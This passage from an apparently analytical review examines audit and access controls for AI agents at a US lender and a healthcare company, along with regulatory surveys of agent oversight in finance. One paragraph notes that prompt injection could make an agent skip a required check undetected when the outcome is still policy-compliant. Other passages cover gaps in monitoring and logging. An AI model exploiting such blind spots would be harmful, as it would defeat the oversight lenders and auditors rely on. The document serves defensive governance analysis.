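The automated process resolved about four in five cases on the same day. The rest went to human reviewers, who finished within a week. At the old volume of 100 cases a day, that would mean about 80 same-day results and 20 cases for the reviewers.

Some referred applicants may have waited longer than the old median of two to three days, but they were probably the harder cases, which may also have been slow under the old process. Even if every referred case took the full seven days, review would add only 1.4 days to the average across all cases (0.2 × 7). Guda and colleagues point out that referring fewer cases would reduce how many people wait, but not how long each waits.

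The automated part could also grow without more staff, up to the number of requests that outside services would accept. For example, if a credit bureau accepts 600 requests an hour and each case needs two, the lender can process at most 300 cases an hour. If a badly planned agent makes three requests per case, the limit falls to 200. Guda and colleagues argue that least privilege therefore improves capacity as well as security. That seems only partly right, because a permission list blocks calls to the wrong tools but doesn't by itself limit how often an agent calls the permitted ones.

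Their argument about the work an audit takes is stronger. If each case produces 40 log entries and the lender handles 100 cases a day, the log will have a million entries after a year of 250 working days. An auditor with a case identifier needs to retrieve only 40 of them, however large the log grows.

These results show that the process was fast, but not whether its decisions were right. Guda and colleagues report no rate of wrongly accepted or refused applicants, and no comparison with a similar process without the controls. The lender automated a partly manual process and tightened its record-keeping in the same project, so it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the speed.

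### What went wrong

The lender's access management system was designed for accounts that each belonged to an employee with a job description. It could not tie a credential to one agent's task, so the agents initially ran on service accounts with far more access than they needed. Access reviews then found permissions that no role justified. Nobody had misused these permissions, but they still counted against the lender because it had to show an auditor that an agent could not have exceeded its task.

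The lender's tool logs were good enough for debugging, but they didn't include the case identifier. An auditor who started from a refused applicant couldn't reliably find the policy lookups and checks behind that refusal, even though the lender had recorded them all. To fix this, the lender had to change every tool to accept the identifier and pass it on, then test and validate each tool again. Afterwards, internal audit could reconstruct the whole chain of tool calls for any case. Another organisation can avoid most of this rework by requiring a case identifier in the specification before anyone builds or buys a tool.

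The most serious failure involved an outdated policy. The lender's compliance team stopped requiring extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new document, but nobody had yet approved it for the agents' policy store, so the agents kept following the old version and demanding the extra checks. Internal audit noticed this, but the system's own monitoring did not. A simulated attack would probably have missed it too, because the agents were working as designed.

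Unnecessary checks inconvenience customers, and Guda and colleagues thought the checks might breach US rules against unfair practices. They don't report how long the problem lasted or how many customers it affected.

The paper is also inconsistent about the order of events. In its section on failures, the human sign-off step already exists and causes the delay that led to the problem. In its section on design patterns, the lender introduces the same step after the failure, as part of the remedy. Perhaps the sign-off came first and the lender added only the version check later. Either way, the remedy described wouldn't stop the same thing from happening again, because the version check only confirms that the agents are using the latest *approved* version, which was still the old one during the delay.

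Guda and colleagues also propose that, while a new version awaits approval, the software should treat the old one as doubtful and send the affected cases to a person. If approval takes three working days and the change affects 30 of each day's 100 cases, the reviewers' daily load would rise from 20 cases to as many as 50 for those three days. A simpler precaution is to approve a new policy before it takes effect, so that the rule requiring documents to be approved and in force switches versions on the right day.

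### The applicants who never became cases

About one in nine applicants couldn't use the process, so they couldn't be approved however creditworthy they were. The lender required two-factor authentication through both a mobile number and an email address, and these applicants had only one of the two working. Typically they had lost access to an old email account or forgotten which address they had registered.

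The team considered a separate route but dropped it. The product's security rules didn't permit authentication through one channel, and a process for recovering lost accounts would have cost more than the product could support.

Out of 900 applicants, about 100 would be unable to start. Of the other 800, 640 would get a same-day result and 160 would go to a reviewer. The headline same-day share is therefore 80 percent of applicants who started, but only 71 percent of all applicants.

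The audit trail also omits these applicants, because the controls attach evidence to a case identifier and they never received one. An auditor could find every logged case in order and not learn that the excluded applicants existed. The lender would have to separately count people who abandon or fail the first step, and check whether they differ from other applicants, for instance in age. It's unclear what the law requires here. Federal credit rules no longer cover unintended disadvantage to a protected group, though Guda and colleagues note that state laws still may.

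### What the theorem proves

Guda and colleagues also provide a mathematical proof about one of their controls, a check that software runs on a case's log before the lender adopts the decision. The check looks for gaps in the numbering of events and confirms that the log contains a reference to a policy, a redaction record for every model call, a decision, and at least one tool call. It then tests the individual entries, for instance whether the agent was allowed to use each tool.

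In words, the theorem states that the check returns "complete" if the case meets all five conditions, and only then. If a condition fails, the software sends the case to a person, so the lender never refuses someone on a basis it can't reconstruct. The proof goes through the conditions one at a time and shows that the check would detect a breach of each. This is useful, but it is a result about the check and the log, and it relies on five assumptions about everything else:

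1. **Nothing bypasses the controls.** If a developer's script calls the credit bureau directly, the log won't contain the call. Guda and colleagues consider this the main danger in practice.
2. **The log has every field that the check needs.** The check can't confirm that an agent used a permitted capability if the log records only the tool's name.
3. **The reference information is right.** If someone gave the agent too broad a role, or the redaction software missed a name, the check will accept the mistake.
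4. **The extraction and redaction software runs inside the permitted territory.** Otherwise personal data has already left before the proxy removes it.
5. **Nobody can alter or delete log entries unnoticed.**

The deployment's worst failure, the outdated policy, shows why the third assumption matters. The policy store still listed the old version as approved, so a case decided under it could have passed the check, and the theorem wouldn't have prevented the failure.

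Even when all five assumptions hold, a decision can be fully reconstructable and still wrong. Suppose an applicant presents a skilful forgery and the document-checking service accepts it. The log will show the right tool, the current policy, a properly redacted model call and a sensible reason for approval. The check will return "complete" even though the lender has given credit to an impostor. Guda and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their model doesn't cover an agent that uses a permitted tool for an improper purpose.

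Prompt injection is a partial exception. An auditor can compare the factors behind a decision with those the policy calls for, and will see a mismatch if planted text made an agent skip a required check. But the auditor won't detect the planted text this way if it led to a result that the policy also allows.

### What can outsiders verify?

The lender's operational and audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm the four-in-five figure or read the audit findings. Guda and colleagues have released code that implements the five conditions, but it runs on synthetic data and is not the production system. One of its tests generates random cases and confirms that the check agrees with the conditions. Others recreate particular faults, including an outdated policy and an altered log entry. Other organisations can use the code to examine the logic, but Guda and colleagues state that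 its output is not evidence for their production results.

The reported failures are more credible than the reported successes because the people who built the system also wrote the account. They had a reason to present its speed favourably, but little reason to invent an embarrassing audit finding. One lender's experience is also enough to show that a failure can happen in real operation, but it doesn't show how common the failure is or what share of cases another lender would resolve in a day.

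### Nine agents at a healthcare company

A second account, *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), describes nine agents at a technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine. The first version, installed on 3 February 2026, had no firewall and no restrictions on where an agent could send data. The company introduced two versions with stronger security over the next five weeks.

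An audit on 11 March found four serious problems on three of the machines. One machine had 12 access credentials in a general settings file, and on two machines any program could read the file with the agent's stored credentials. The company fixed all four problems the same day. Several less serious problems were still open when Maiti wrote. The other six machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings.

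A tenth participant, an AI agent with access to the whole fleet, carried out the audit. This made frequent checks cheap, but it also made the agent the most valuable target for an attacker. The company records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't change. Maiti suggests also separating the system that finds problems from the one that fixes them, as banks do with analysts and approvers.

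Some of the paper's claims go beyond its evidence. Maiti refers to a 90-day deployment, but the dates given, 3 February to 11 March, span 36 days. The company was still working towards the complete design, with isolated agents and a proxy that keeps credentials away from them, so the audit results don't measure it. Maiti also compares the design with 11 cases from a study of agent failures and counts nine as directly addressed, but one of those nine is an example of agents helping each other, which needed no defence. The comparison is based on reasoning about what the design should stop, and the company didn't repeat the attacks to test it.

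At first, the healthcare company and the lender both gave agents broad or poorly protected access because that was the easiest way to get them running. Both found the problem by inspecting accounts and files, which any organisation can do now without special tools.

Their results otherwise measure different things. Maiti reports how securely the company set up its machines, but not whether the agents did their work well. Katerenchuk and colleagues report a fall in unresolved customer queries at a US credit union, which reflects the quality of service but not who could see which records. Guda and colleagues report speed and audit findings. None of the three accounts covers speed, accuracy and the performance of the controls together, and an organisation needs all three measures to judge whether the controls are worthwhile.

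### How many organisations have these controls?

Surveys can show whether such problems are widespread, though they give much less detail. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority collected responses from 196 firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports these results from the full survey:

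| Finding | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Use agents to support decisions | 80% |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents that need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Carry out ongoing monitoring | About half |
| Carry out periodic reviews of their systems | About half |

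The most important result is that at least 40 or so of the 105 firms have a policy but no ongoing monitoring. This minimum assumes that every firm that monitors its systems also has a policy. Only about half test for data leaks. The true figures may be worse, because firms were describing themselves to their own regulators, and those willing to complete a long questionnaire about AI may be better organised than the rest. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only.

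Few of these firms let agents do what the US lender's agents do. According to DIGIT, no more than 9 percent used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as starting payments or approving customer outcomes. Most UK firms therefore have time to add case identifiers to their tools before an agent decides a customer's application.

Another survey found much wider use of autonomous agents. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found agents at 62 percent of financial firms, and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58 percent of all firms, against 2 percent in the UK survey. Much of the difference is probably due to how autonomy is defined. The UK figure counts only agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. If agents that act within fixed rules also count, the UK figure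 is at least 46 percent. An organisation comparing itself with others should therefore ask what an agent may do without approval rather than rely on the word "autonomous".

Firms and their supervisors also disagree about who is responsible. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities. The most common answer among the authorities, given by 38 percent, was that the regulated institution should bear primary responsibility. In contrast, 18 percent of financial firms and 16 percent of AI suppliers agreed, and both groups most often preferred to decide case by case. These opinions don't change existing duties, but a firm that expects to share the blame with its supplier may put less effort into its own records and then find that its examiner holds it responsible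 anyway.

The best evidence about the controls themselves comes from Australia's financial supervisor, APRA (2026), which examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It found that their systems for managing identity and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents. This fits the figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, in which only a minority of organisations give agents their own identities. Most of the institutions APRA examined recognised that existing standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice. Few monitored their models continuously, and few had tested a way to replace a critical AI supplier. In many cases, the institutions relied on written policy or on checks after the fact to keep staff from using unapproved AI tools, instead of blocking them.

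APRA gives no percentages and chose which institutions to examine, so its findings can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry. The findings are still worrying because these institutions are large and have more money for controls than most.

At round-table discussions summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants said their traditional way of validating models wouldn't be sustainable as AI agents become more common. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do.

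Internal audit may be the most urgent gap. At the US lender, auditors found the outdated policy after the system's monitoring had missed it. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lack the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where agents are involved. An institution with the same fault and a weaker audit team could keep imposing the wrong checks for months without knowing it, and so would not report the problem in a survey.
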